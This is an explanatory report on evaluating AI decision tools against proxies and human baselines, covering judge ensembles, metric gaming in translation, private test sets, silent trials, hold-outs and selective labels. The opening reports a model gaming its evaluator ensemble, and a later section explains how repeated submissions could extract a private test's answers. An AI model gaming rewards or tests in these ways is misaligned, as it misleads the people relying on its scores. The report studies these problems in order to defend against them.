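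In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems using the verdicts of several evaluator models. The model's accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the result of training on it approaches the result of training on the true goal. If the models share a bias, the result approaches a biased one instead. Developers have reduced the computing resources that ensembles need, for example by giving all the members a common core, though this may make shared errors more likely. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles often still require extra resources for training or use.

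### How much an extra judge adds

A standard formula gives the value of extra judges. Suppose J judges score the same answers, each judge's errors have a variance of σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error in their average score then has a variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

This equals the variance for J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. If the correlation ρ is positive, that number cannot exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, for example, even a million judges give no lower variance than two independent ones.

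Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend this to a developer who generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance from the formula. The table shows this bound for the best of 100 answers when each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

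| Judges | Correlation between their errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Largest expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 30 points |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 14 points |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 24 points |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 22 points |

Going from five correlated judges to 100 lowers the upper limit on overstatement by only two points. Five judges with unrelated errors would have a much lower limit than either group. The actual overstatement may be smaller than these limits.

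Comparing the judges with each other can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives an answer eight out of ten, the answer may deserve an eight, or it may deserve a five and have impressed them all with its length. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help, because the judges agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that an evaluator needs outside evidence or further assumptions to tell the two cases apart.

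The outside evidence can also be misleading. If human reviewers make random errors, comparing the judges with them will make the judges appear to share an error that they don't have. A second source whose errors are unrelated to the reviewers' can correct for this. This works best when the second source is a different kind of check, such as an exact calculation.

### When translation systems are built around a metric

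Machine translation researchers have often optimised a system for one metric and evaluated it with another, assuming that the second is a fair check. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. In one experiment, a language model produced 20 translations of each passage, and a metric chose which one to keep. The figures are for English to Chinese.

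| Score on | Ordinary output | Chosen with COMET | Chosen with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| BLEURT | 72.9 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| BLEU | 44.5 | 40.2 | 39.1 |

COMET and BLEURT are trained models that score translations, while BLEU counts words and phrases that match a human translation. Each trained metric rose when the researchers used it to choose translations, and BLEU fell both times. In the other three language directions, choosing with one trained metric also raised the other. Some of this improvement appears to have been false, because choosing with BLEURT tended to raise a passage's COMET score even when the translation was no better on a word-matching metric. Trained metrics probably share some mistakes because developers train them on similar data.

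A public competition in 2024 had the same problem. One entrant, Tower-v2, used COMET to choose its translations. The organisers' preliminary ranking averaged two trained metrics, neither of them the version of COMET that Tower-v2 used. Automatic metrics put Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not.

Pombal and colleagues then compared several rankings with the human one, on a scale where 1 means full agreement about which of two systems is better and how confident one can be in that judgement. For pairs that included Tower-v2, COMET scored 0.828, even though the entrant had optimised for it. An average of other metrics, calculated using the organisers' method, scored 0.820. Averaging therefore did not fix the problem, and a different metric was no more reliable than COMET.

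Their own remedy estimates what a system's COMET score would have been if nobody had used COMET to build it. A statistical model learns how COMET relates to other metrics on ordinary translations, then predicts the suspect system's COMET score from its other scores. The corrected ranking also scored 0.828 overall. Among the best systems it scored 0.685, compared with 0.678 for plain COMET. These gains are very small, though a version using different metrics reached 0.866 overall.

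An extra metric has to be reasonably accurate as well as make different errors from the original metric. The word-matching metric chrF is unlikely to share COMET's errors, but it scored only 0.596 because it is a poor guide to quality.

### Manheim's four defences

Manheim recommends diversifying metrics, keeping them secret, randomising them and choosing part of them afterwards. He supports these recommendations with reasoning and examples, but not with experiments measuring how much gaming each one prevents.

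Using several metrics helps by giving people a reason to care about parts of the goal they would otherwise neglect. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art count for nothing. Adding even a crude measure, such as hours spent on art, gives the school a reason to keep its art lessons. But the evaluator has to work out how people could game each new metric, and staff may no longer know what to concentrate on.

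Secrecy prevents people from aiming at the exact measure. For example, pupils who know an exam's subject but not its questions have a reason to study the whole subject. If they didn't know the subject either, the exam would give them no reason to study. Secrets also leak, because people work out what the evaluator measures from who gets rewarded, and an official whose own performance depends on good results has a motive to drop hints. The earlier version of *Building less-flawed metrics* adds that someone who knows the usual types of question has an unfair advantage even without seeing the questions. Manheim therefore thinks that secret metrics work best if the evaluator uses them once and then changes them.

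With randomisation, people know the possible metrics but not which ones will count. Suppose a department decides whether a supplier earns a £100,000 bonus by drawing one of ten metrics at random at the end of the year. A trick that costs £20,000 and secures a good result on one metric has an expected return of £10,000, so it isn't worth trying. If the supplier had known the metric in advance, the trick would have made a profit of £80,000.

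However, an honest improvement that affects only one metric also returns just £10,000. Randomisation favours anything that raises many metrics at once. That includes useful work, such as gathering better evidence before deciding a claim, but also tricks, so randomisation doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. It can also seem unfair, since two suppliers with equally good records may get different bonuses by luck. And if the department draws the weights at random, they won't reflect what matters most to it.

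The evaluator can also decide part of the metric after the work is done. The department might publish ten metrics in January and announce that it will drop any that turn out to be distorted. A supplier that rushed its decisions to look fast could then find that speed no longer counts. But officials could drop whichever metrics make their favourite supplier look bad. Manheim suggests limiting the later choice to removing or reweighting metrics from a published list, and leaving it to someone with no stake in the result. Even then, suppliers don't learn what counted until the end of the year, which weakens the incentive.

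### Private tests, fresh questions and secure scoring

For AI systems, secrecy usually means a private test set, whose questions and answers the evaluator doesn't publish. This removes the easiest route to contamination, which undermined SWE-bench Verified because its problems and solutions were public.

Even a private test can reveal its answers through its scores. Suppose a supplier has the 1,000 questions in a yes-or-no test, but not the answers, and can submit as often as it likes. By changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls, it can work out the entire answer key in about 1,000 submissions. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting submissions or reporting only rounded scores. The Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, reports a new score only when a submission beats the supplier's previous best by a set margin, so small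 changes reveal very little.

Keeping a test secret also depends on where the system runs. If the department sends its test claims to a model on the supplier's computers, the supplier can record every question, and the test is no longer private after its first use. In secure scoring, the supplier instead hands over a fixed version of the system, and the department runs it on machines with no outside connection. Some suppliers will refuse to hand over a valuable model. A neutral laboratory could then run the test, or a contract could forbid the supplier to keep the questions. A contract is much weaker protection, because the department may never find out about a breach.

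Rotation limits the damage from any leak. If the department replaces a fifth of its 1,000 test claims every quarter, no claim stays in use for longer than five quarters. The new claims also help to detect contamination. If a tool decides 90% of the 800 older claims correctly but only 84% of the 200 new ones, the cause could be contamination, or the new claims could be harder. To check, the department can give both sets to a system that cannot have seen either, or to caseworkers who haven't. If they do equally well on both, contamination is the more likely explanation. The margin of error on the tool's six-point gap is about 5.5 points either way, so a smaller gap could be due to chance.

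Rotation costs money because reviewers have to establish the right answer for every new claim. It also makes this year's score harder to compare with last year's. The department can run the old tool on the new claims to compare both tools on the same test.

None of these methods stops a developer from tuning a system to the kind of question a test contains. Secrecy also does not improve a poor proxy. A private test that counted only successful appeals would miss the same wrongful refusals as a public one.

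### What to publish

People disagree about how much of an evaluation to disclose. A supplier that knows the exact metric can optimize for it. But if the department hides the metric, outsiders can't check whether it is any good, and suppliers can't tell what they need to improve or whether they have grounds to challenge a result.

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace a similar argument in computer security to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. They accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because an attacker may find an unpublished flaw before the owner does. Outside researchers often find flaws that the designers missed, and publishing those flaws teaches other designers to avoid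 them.

The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified support this view. Anyone could compare the problem descriptions with the tests, so an outsider could have found the missing function name. In a private benchmark, the same defect could have lowered scores for years without any developer knowing why.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a proxy metric becomes easier to game as soon as people know the rule, even if they never see a test question. A good cipher is just as hard to break when everyone knows how it works, since its security depends on a secret key. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore more useful as a guide to designing metrics than as a reason to publish every existing one. If a metric would fail once suppliers knew about it, the department should look for a better metric before relying on secrecy.

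An evaluation can be public in some parts and private in others, and Hall and colleagues do not call for disclosing every detail. The test questions are like the secret key because the department can replace them after a leak.

| Part of the evaluation | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The goal, the metrics and any minimum scores | Everyone, before the test |
| How reviewers choose claims and decide the right answers | Everyone, before the test |
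| Test claims and answers in current use | The evaluator and an independent auditor |
| Retired test claims, with personal details removed | Everyone, after rotation |
| Results for each group, and how often each supplier submitted | Everyone, after the test |

Publishing retired claims lets outsiders look for bad questions, though only after the department has used them. Until then, everyone has to trust the evaluator and the auditor. That trust is easier to justify if neither takes money from a supplier. FrontierMath had this problem because OpenAI paid for it.

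Claimants have a separate interest in disclosure, because the department uses the tool to judge them and they usually can't opt out. They need to know that the department used a tool, what evidence it considered and how to challenge the decision. For benefit eligibility, disclosing this creates little risk of gaming, since the law already sets out the conditions and someone who changes her circumstances to meet them qualifies. A fraud detector is harder to explain safely. If the department announced that it checks every claim above £5,000, dishonest claimants would ask for £4,999. The department could still publish the detector's error rates and the kinds of information it uses, while keeping the exact threshold private.

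## How is a system tested alongside the human process it would replace?

Even if a tool's test score hasn't been gamed, the tool may still decide claims worse than the caseworkers it would replace. Comparing results before and after its introduction won't show whether it does better, because other things change at the same time. In 2017, New Jersey began using an algorithm to assess defendants' risk, and pretrial detention there later fell by 67%. But Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of wider reforms by prosecutors.

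A department can make a better comparison by replaying past cases, running the tool silently, holding back a random share of cases for people to decide, or carrying out a randomised trial. The tool affects real decisions only in the last two, so the department can learn more from them but can also do harm if the tool is bad.

### Replaying past cases

For a replay, the department takes a sample of last year's claims and removes the decisions and anything staff added to the files afterwards. It gives the tool the information the caseworkers had when they made their decisions, then compares the tool's answers with theirs. This is quick and cheap, and the department can run ten rival tools on the same claims.

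A replay can make a tool look better than it is. Old files may contain clues to the decision, such as a form that caseworkers send only when they are about to refuse, and the supplier may have trained the tool on some of the same claims. Last year's claims may also differ from this year's, and a replay doesn't show the department how caseworkers would use the tool's advice.

### Running the tool silently

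In a silent run, the tool handles each new claim as it arrives, but only the evaluators see its output. Caseworkers decide as usual, and the evaluators then compare the two sets of decisions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that live data reflect the real mix of cases and the way staff collect information, while old data may not.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients without telling the doctors its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen cut-off the model predicted surgery for every kidney.

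The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. Because they had used these patients to find the fault, they needed a different group to test the fix. On a second silent run, after retraining, the AUC was about 0.91. Replaying the hospital's stored JPEGs would not have revealed the problem.

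Hiding the output also protects patients while the tool is unproven. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in which radiologists never saw the tool's findings, so the tool could not delay anyone's care or cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. Because staff don't see the output, a silent run cannot show whether they would use the tool well.

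Many silent runs also measure too little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 qualifying studies, most of which reported technical scores such as AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against a clinical ground truth at the hospital itself. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for such runs in healthcare. One of them, Melissa McCradden, would like silent runs to be mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

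### Prospective benchmarking

*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes that government agencies adopting an AI tool keep a random hold-out of cases for people to decide in the usual way. The paper calls this prospective benchmarking, because the agency plans the comparison in advance instead of trying to reconstruct the tool's effect later. Since cases are assigned to the two groups by chance, any large difference in results probably comes from how the agency handled the cases.

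Their examples come from American federal agencies. The Social Security Administration, which decides disability benefits, has a system called Insight that flags possible errors in judges' draft decisions. The agency could switch Insight off for a random set of cases and compare them with cases decided with it on. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial market laws, uses risk scores to help decide whom to investigate. Its investigators could fully investigate some cases without seeing the scores. The Patent and Trademark Office could similarly disable its trademark search system for a random set of applications.

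Engstrom and Ho claim four benefits, starting with proper validation, which they find badly lacking. When the Social Security Administration tried grouping similar disability cases, it compared branches that volunteered for the new method with branches that refused it. The volunteers may simply have had keener managers, so their better results don't prove that grouping helped. A random hold-out avoids this problem. It can also show when a model relies on outdated patterns. For example, a model might keep rating a network of investment advisers as high-risk when a human investigator would know that prosecutors had dealt with the network last year.

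The hold-out also supplies fresh human decisions for updating the tool when claimants change or when companies learn to fool it. If a contractor built the tool and won't reveal how it works, the agency can still require the tool to meet a standard set by the hold-out. Staff who still decide whole cases also keep the skills to do so.

On its own, a hold-out shows that two groups of decisions differ, but not which decisions are right. If the tool grants 30% of its claims and caseworkers grant 34% of theirs, the errors could be in either group. Engstrom and Ho suggest that teams of reviewers could set the standard for how staff should handle cases.

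Engstrom and Ho also acknowledge that the tool may influence the people in the hold-out. Judges who are used to Insight may look only for the errors it flags, and so miss the same errors as the system. Engstrom and Ho recommend including staff with long experience from before the tool arrived, though this gets harder as those people retire. Staff who want the tool to fail, perhaps because they fear for their jobs, may take unusual care over the hold-out cases. Others may favour the tool and make too little effort. Working in teams should make this less likely. Engstrom and Ho add that extra care may be welcome because the agency can learn from it, but it still makes the ordinary human process look better than it is.

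They leave open how large the hold-out should be, how often to repeat it, and who should decide to withdraw a tool. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* already advises agencies in New South Wales to regularly hold out a sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system.

### Randomising the tool's advice

In a hold-out, the tool is already the normal process and people decide a small share of cases. A department that has not yet decided whether to adopt a tool can instead run a randomised trial with larger groups, called arms. It might randomly assign a third of claims to caseworkers alone, a third to caseworkers who see the tool's recommendation, and a third to the tool alone, then track the claimants' appeals and debts for a year.

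*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial of this kind in an American court. A judge received the defendant's risk scores and a release recommendation in a randomly selected set of cases, and neither in the rest. Because the judge made every decision, the trial measured the effect of the advice, which no replay or silent run can do. It did not directly test an algorithm deciding alone.

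A caseworker who uses the tool on half of her claims may apply what she learns from it to the other half, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. The department can avoid this by randomising caseworkers or whole offices, but it then needs more claims.

Trials are slow and expensive, and they are rare even in medicine. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States were linked to registered prospective trials. *AI as an intervention* recommends using past data and silent runs to choose the best candidate before paying for a trial.

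### Why agreement with people is not accuracy

How often a tool agrees with officials can be a misleading score, though it is easy to calculate because their decisions are already on file. Suppose an official is right on 90% of yes-or-no claims. The table shows how often three tools would agree with her.

| Tool | Accuracy | Agreement with the official |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her decisions, including her mistakes | 90% | 100% |
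| Is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers | 90% | 82% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 90% |

In the second row, the tool and the official are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. The flawless tool agrees with the official less often than the copy does, so a department that chose by agreement rate would choose the wrong tool. A tool that agrees with this official on 82% of claims could have any accuracy from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of her errors it shares.

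Researchers still rely on such comparisons. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of software that analyses images of the eye, and 22% of them compared the software with people and used no other reference standard. Even the Toronto model had a related weakness, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If that surgery was unnecessary, a correct prediction of no obstruction would count as an error.

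### Building a reference standard with a blind panel

For benefit claims, a panel of experienced adjudicators can supply the reference standard. Three adjudicators who had no part in the original decision each read the full evidence and write down an answer. They don't see each other's answers, the caseworker's decision or the tool's. The majority answer becomes the standard. If each adjudicator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. This advantage shrinks if they all misunderstand the same rule.

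The panel should also answer the same question as the caseworkers. *Judging facts, judging norms* finds that people label cases differently when asked about facts than when asked for a judgment. If caseworkers have to decide whether a claimant can walk 50 metres "safely and reliably", the panel should decide that too, and not merely whether she can walk 50 metres.

When the tool and the caseworker have decided the same yes-or-no claims, as in a replay or silent run, the panel can find out which is more accurate by reviewing only the claims on which they disagree. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those claims don't affect the difference in accuracy. In the example above, this would reduce the panel's work to 18% of the claims. The department should still mix in a random sample of claims on which they agreed. Otherwise the panel would know that one of the two decisions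 in every file was wrong, and nobody would find the mistakes that the tool and the caseworker share. In a hold-out or trial, each claim has only one decision, so the panel has to review a random sample from each group.

When experts disagree about a case, the department can ask them to discuss it, obtain more evidence, or refer it to a senior adjudicator. It should not quietly drop the case, because that would remove many of the hardest claims and make both the system and the human adjudicators look more accurate. If the law allows either answer, the evaluators can accept both.

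They can also check whether the disputed cases change the result. Suppose the panel is unanimous on 900 of 1,000 claims, on which the tool makes 50 errors and the caseworkers 70. On the other 100 claims, the tool and the caseworkers gave different answers ten times. Even if the tool was wrong all ten times, it would have made ten fewer errors overall. If they had differed 30 times, the tool could have made ten more, and the department would have to resolve those cases before choosing.

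### Outcomes that nobody sees

A panel can judge whether a claimant met the legal conditions, but it cannot supply the missing outcomes for people whom officials jailed or refused, a problem called selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem at a company that made very small loans. If an officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right, but there was no such record if the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved.

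Training on such records also changes what a model predicts. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the aim is to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of an outcome Y given the recorded facts X. A model trained only on people whom judges released estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means release. The two differ if judges considered anything that isn't in X.

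Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of them miss their trial. An algorithm would also release 700, of whom judges released 600 and jailed 100. Of those 600, 60 missed their trial, but nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have missed theirs. The algorithm's total could therefore be from 60 to 160 missed trials. It does better than the judges only if fewer than 45 of those 100 people would have missed their trial.

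The easiest remedy is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same records. If similar released defendants missed trial 20% of the time, the algorithm's total is 80 and it wins. But judges may have jailed some people because of unrecorded threats they made in court. If 60 of the 100 would have missed trial, the total is 120 and the algorithm loses. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that several existing methods assume past decisions did not depend on such unrecorded facts.

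*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The evaluator knows the outcomes for all of the lenient judges' 90 and lets the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judges. If 15 of the 90 missed their trial and the algorithm's ten include six of those 15, nine remain. If 12 of the strict judges' 80 missed trial, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did.

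This comparison works only if the judges see similar defendants. The algorithm also benefits from the lenient judges' work, since they had already jailed ten people, and no one can tell from the records whether any of those ten could have been released safely. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual on this approach, adds that each judge's measured leniency is unreliable when it is based on few cases. With many judges, this can bias some estimates of a decision's effects, and the manual recommends a method that corrects for it.

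In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, but the researchers found that violent crime and racial disparities could also fall at the same time. This is strong evidence that judges' predictions could be improved. The exact percentages are less certain, because evaluating a rule that releases people whom judges jailed requires estimating what those people would have done if released. Real judges might also ignore the algorithm, as some caseworkers have done.

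If experts nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, evaluators can use that decision in place of an unknown outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this idea in simulations based on calls to child-abuse hotlines, where nobody learns the outcome of a case that staff screen out. The method beat the alternatives except in its known failure mode, in which experts agree because they share a prejudice.

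An organisation can also collect some of the missing outcomes. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) considers an insurer that receives ten car accident claims in a day and has time to investigate only one. Always investigating the most suspicious claim can teach the insurer the wrong pattern, because it never checks the others. The paper recommends choosing at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious claims. This method found the true pattern in simulations, though the researchers have not proved that it always will. A lender could likewise approve a few small loans at random, but few courts would use this method because it would mean releasing some dangerous defendants.

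*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows how a randomised trial can avoid part of the problem without any of these steps. To illustrate with D'Amour's loan example, suppose each arm of the trial has 1,000 applicants, and an unknown number Q in each would default if they got a loan.

| | Officers alone | Officers with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 700 | 720 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 100 | 90 |
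| Applicants refused | 300 | 280 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Q − 100 | Q − 90 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 400 − Q | 370 − Q |

Randomisation makes Q about the same in both arms, so it cancels when we subtract. We can therefore calculate that officers with AI advice made ten fewer bad loans and 30 fewer wrongful refusals, without knowing the total number of wrongful refusals. The calculation assumes that the advice affects repayment only through the decision to lend, and that one applicant's decision doesn't affect another's outcome. For an AI system that would decide alone, the trial gives only a range, which gets wider as the system approves more of the people whom officers refused.

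### How many cases a test needs

Suppose caseworkers make errors on 10% of claims and the department hopes that a tool will reduce this to 8%. For a trial with two equal arms, a standard formula for the number of claims in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 claims in each arm.

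| Fall in the error rate | Claims needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | 430 |
| From 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| From 10% to 9% | 13,500 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of claims needed, so a small pilot can detect only a large change. If a minority group makes up a tenth of claimants, detecting the same two-point fall within that group takes about 32,000 claims in each arm, unless the department oversamples that group.

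A silent run needs fewer claims because the tool and the caseworkers decide the same ones. If their errors are independent, about 3,200 claims are enough in total, instead of 6,400. If six of the tool's eight errors per 100 claims are on claims that caseworkers also get wrong, about 1,200 would be enough.

Other complications increase the number of claims needed. If the panel gives a random wrong answer on 5% of claims, error rates of 10% and 8% will appear as 14% and 12.2%, and the trial needs about 5,500 claims in each arm. Randomising caseworkers instead of claims can increase the number even more. With 100 claims per caseworker, it doubles if only 1% of the variation in errors comes from differences between caseworkers. Sample-size calculations are easy to do in advance, but only 22% of the eye-imaging studies reported one.

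### What makes a human baseline fair

A system should be compared with the process the department would otherwise use. Liu and colleagues call this the bureaucratic counterfactual, and it may include manual rules and priority categories as well as individual judgment. Researchers often measure something more artificial, or don't explain what they measured. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks, mostly tests of how well AI models understand images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

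The time and information available to caseworkers affect the test results. A caseworker who normally has 30 minutes for a claim will make fewer mistakes with two hours and more with ten minutes. If the tool reads only the scanned file, giving caseworkers the same file shows whether they or the tool interpret it better. But if caseworkers normally telephone claimants to clear up gaps, banning the calls would make the current service look worse than it is. A department deciding whether to replace the service should let them make the calls and include the cost in the comparison.

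If a tool and caseworkers handle different mixes of cases, the comparison can favor the less accurate one. Suppose caseworkers get 5% of easy claims and 20% of hard claims wrong. If the tool takes all the easy claims, gets 6% wrong, and leaves the hard ones to caseworkers, the department's figures will show a 6% error rate for the tool and 20% for the caseworkers, even though caseworkers are more accurate on easy claims. Assigning claims at random prevents this, as long as the department counts every claim assigned to the tool in the tool's group, including those the tool passes to a person.

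The people tested should also be typical of those who make the decisions. Volunteers may be keener than their colleagues, and most claimants don't get the best adjudicator in the country. A committee isn't typical either if one caseworker normally decides alone. A tool that is right on 95% of claims would be less accurate than the three-person panel described above, but more accurate than any one of its members, who are each right on 90%.

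*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, says developers should describe any human baseline they use. They should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, how they scored, and any differences between their test and the model's. If there was no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. Reporting these details makes an unfair comparison easier to spot but doesn't prevent one, so a department should still agree on the test conditions with the supplier beforehand.

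### Is it fair to hold cases back?

Some people object that a hold-out denies part of the public a better process if the tool works. Engstrom and Ho reply that when an agency first adopts a tool, nobody yet knows whether it is better. They accept that the objection has more force when strong evidence already supports the technology.

Going without a hold-out can also do more harm than keeping one. Suppose a department decides 10,000 claims a year, with caseworkers deciding 500 as a hold-out and the tool deciding the rest. The caseworkers make errors on 10% of their claims. If the tool's error rate is 8%, the hold-out causes ten extra errors. If the tool's error rate is 12%, the tool causes 190 extra errors on the other 9,500 claims, and without a hold-out the department might never find out.

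However, a hold-out of 500 claims a year is too small to detect a two-point difference quickly. Holding back 3,200 claims would give an answer within a year but would cause 64 extra errors if the tool is better by that much. A large, brief hold-out is probably fairer than one so small that the department learns nothing. A silent run beforehand would reduce the chance of exposing thousands of claimants to a bad tool.

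Random assignment may still seem arbitrary to a claimant, but the existing process often depends on chance too, since many offices assign cases by rota and some officials are stricter than others. Both groups should have the same right of appeal, and officials should be able to move someone to the other process in an emergency. The evaluators would still count that person in her original group, so that the move doesn't bias the comparison.

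## What have comparisons with human decision-makers found?

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

The randomised trial of advice to a judge, mentioned in the previous section, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or sets cash bail, which they must deposit before release. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate whether they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random half of cases.

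In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. They counted cash bail as a false positive when the person would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative when the person went on to commit one. Seeing the algorithm's risk score made no significant difference to the judge's overall error rate or to either kind of error.

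The judge did take some notice of it, as the counts in an earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* show.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, score recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |

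Agreement rose from 70% to 76%, which a department using agreement as its metric would have recorded as a success. The share of people given cash bail hardly changed (25% and 26%).

No defendant in the trial had their bail decided by the score alone, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case, so they could estimate a range for how it would have done. The judge released 195 people against the recommendation. If, for example, 146 of them committed no new crime, the score would have given all 146 cash bail unnecessarily, but it would have spared the 89 people on whom only the judge imposed bail. Nobody knows how many of those 89 needed it, which is the problem of selective labels again. Even if none did, the score would have made 57 more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge. In their actual calculation, the researchers narrowed the range further by combining both halves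 of the trial, and they also found that the score alone would produce substantially more false positives.

False negatives did not differ significantly, so the overall comparison depends on how much weight each type of error gets. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts for at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. At lower weights the result was ambiguous, and the score was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried. If the two errors count equally, the score's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants, but not for defendants as a whole.

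Some of this gap comes from the formula's threshold for recommending cash bail, which it did in 36% of cases. A rule that imposes bail more often will usually also impose it unnecessarily more often. Kleinberg and his colleagues held the number of people jailed constant when they found that an algorithm could outperform judges. The Wisconsin result is therefore good evidence against following this score's recommendations but weaker evidence that the judge predicts better than any algorithm could.

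The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model, to choose between bail and release from the same facts the score uses. It too would have imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge in every group they examined. The model is now several generations old, and it had much less information about each case than the judge.

The study's main weakness is that it covers one county and only about 40% of the cases in the trial. It also judges each decision by what would have happened on a signature bond, so it doesn't measure whether cash bail prevents crime, even though some people pay their bail and go home the same day.

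### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the first reading, hoping to conduct fewer investigations and find problems in a higher share of them. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

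Amsterdam gave journalists its welfare fraud model and ran their tests on the city's own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four fairness metrics for the first version of the model.

| Metric | What it measures | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
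| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three metrics, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

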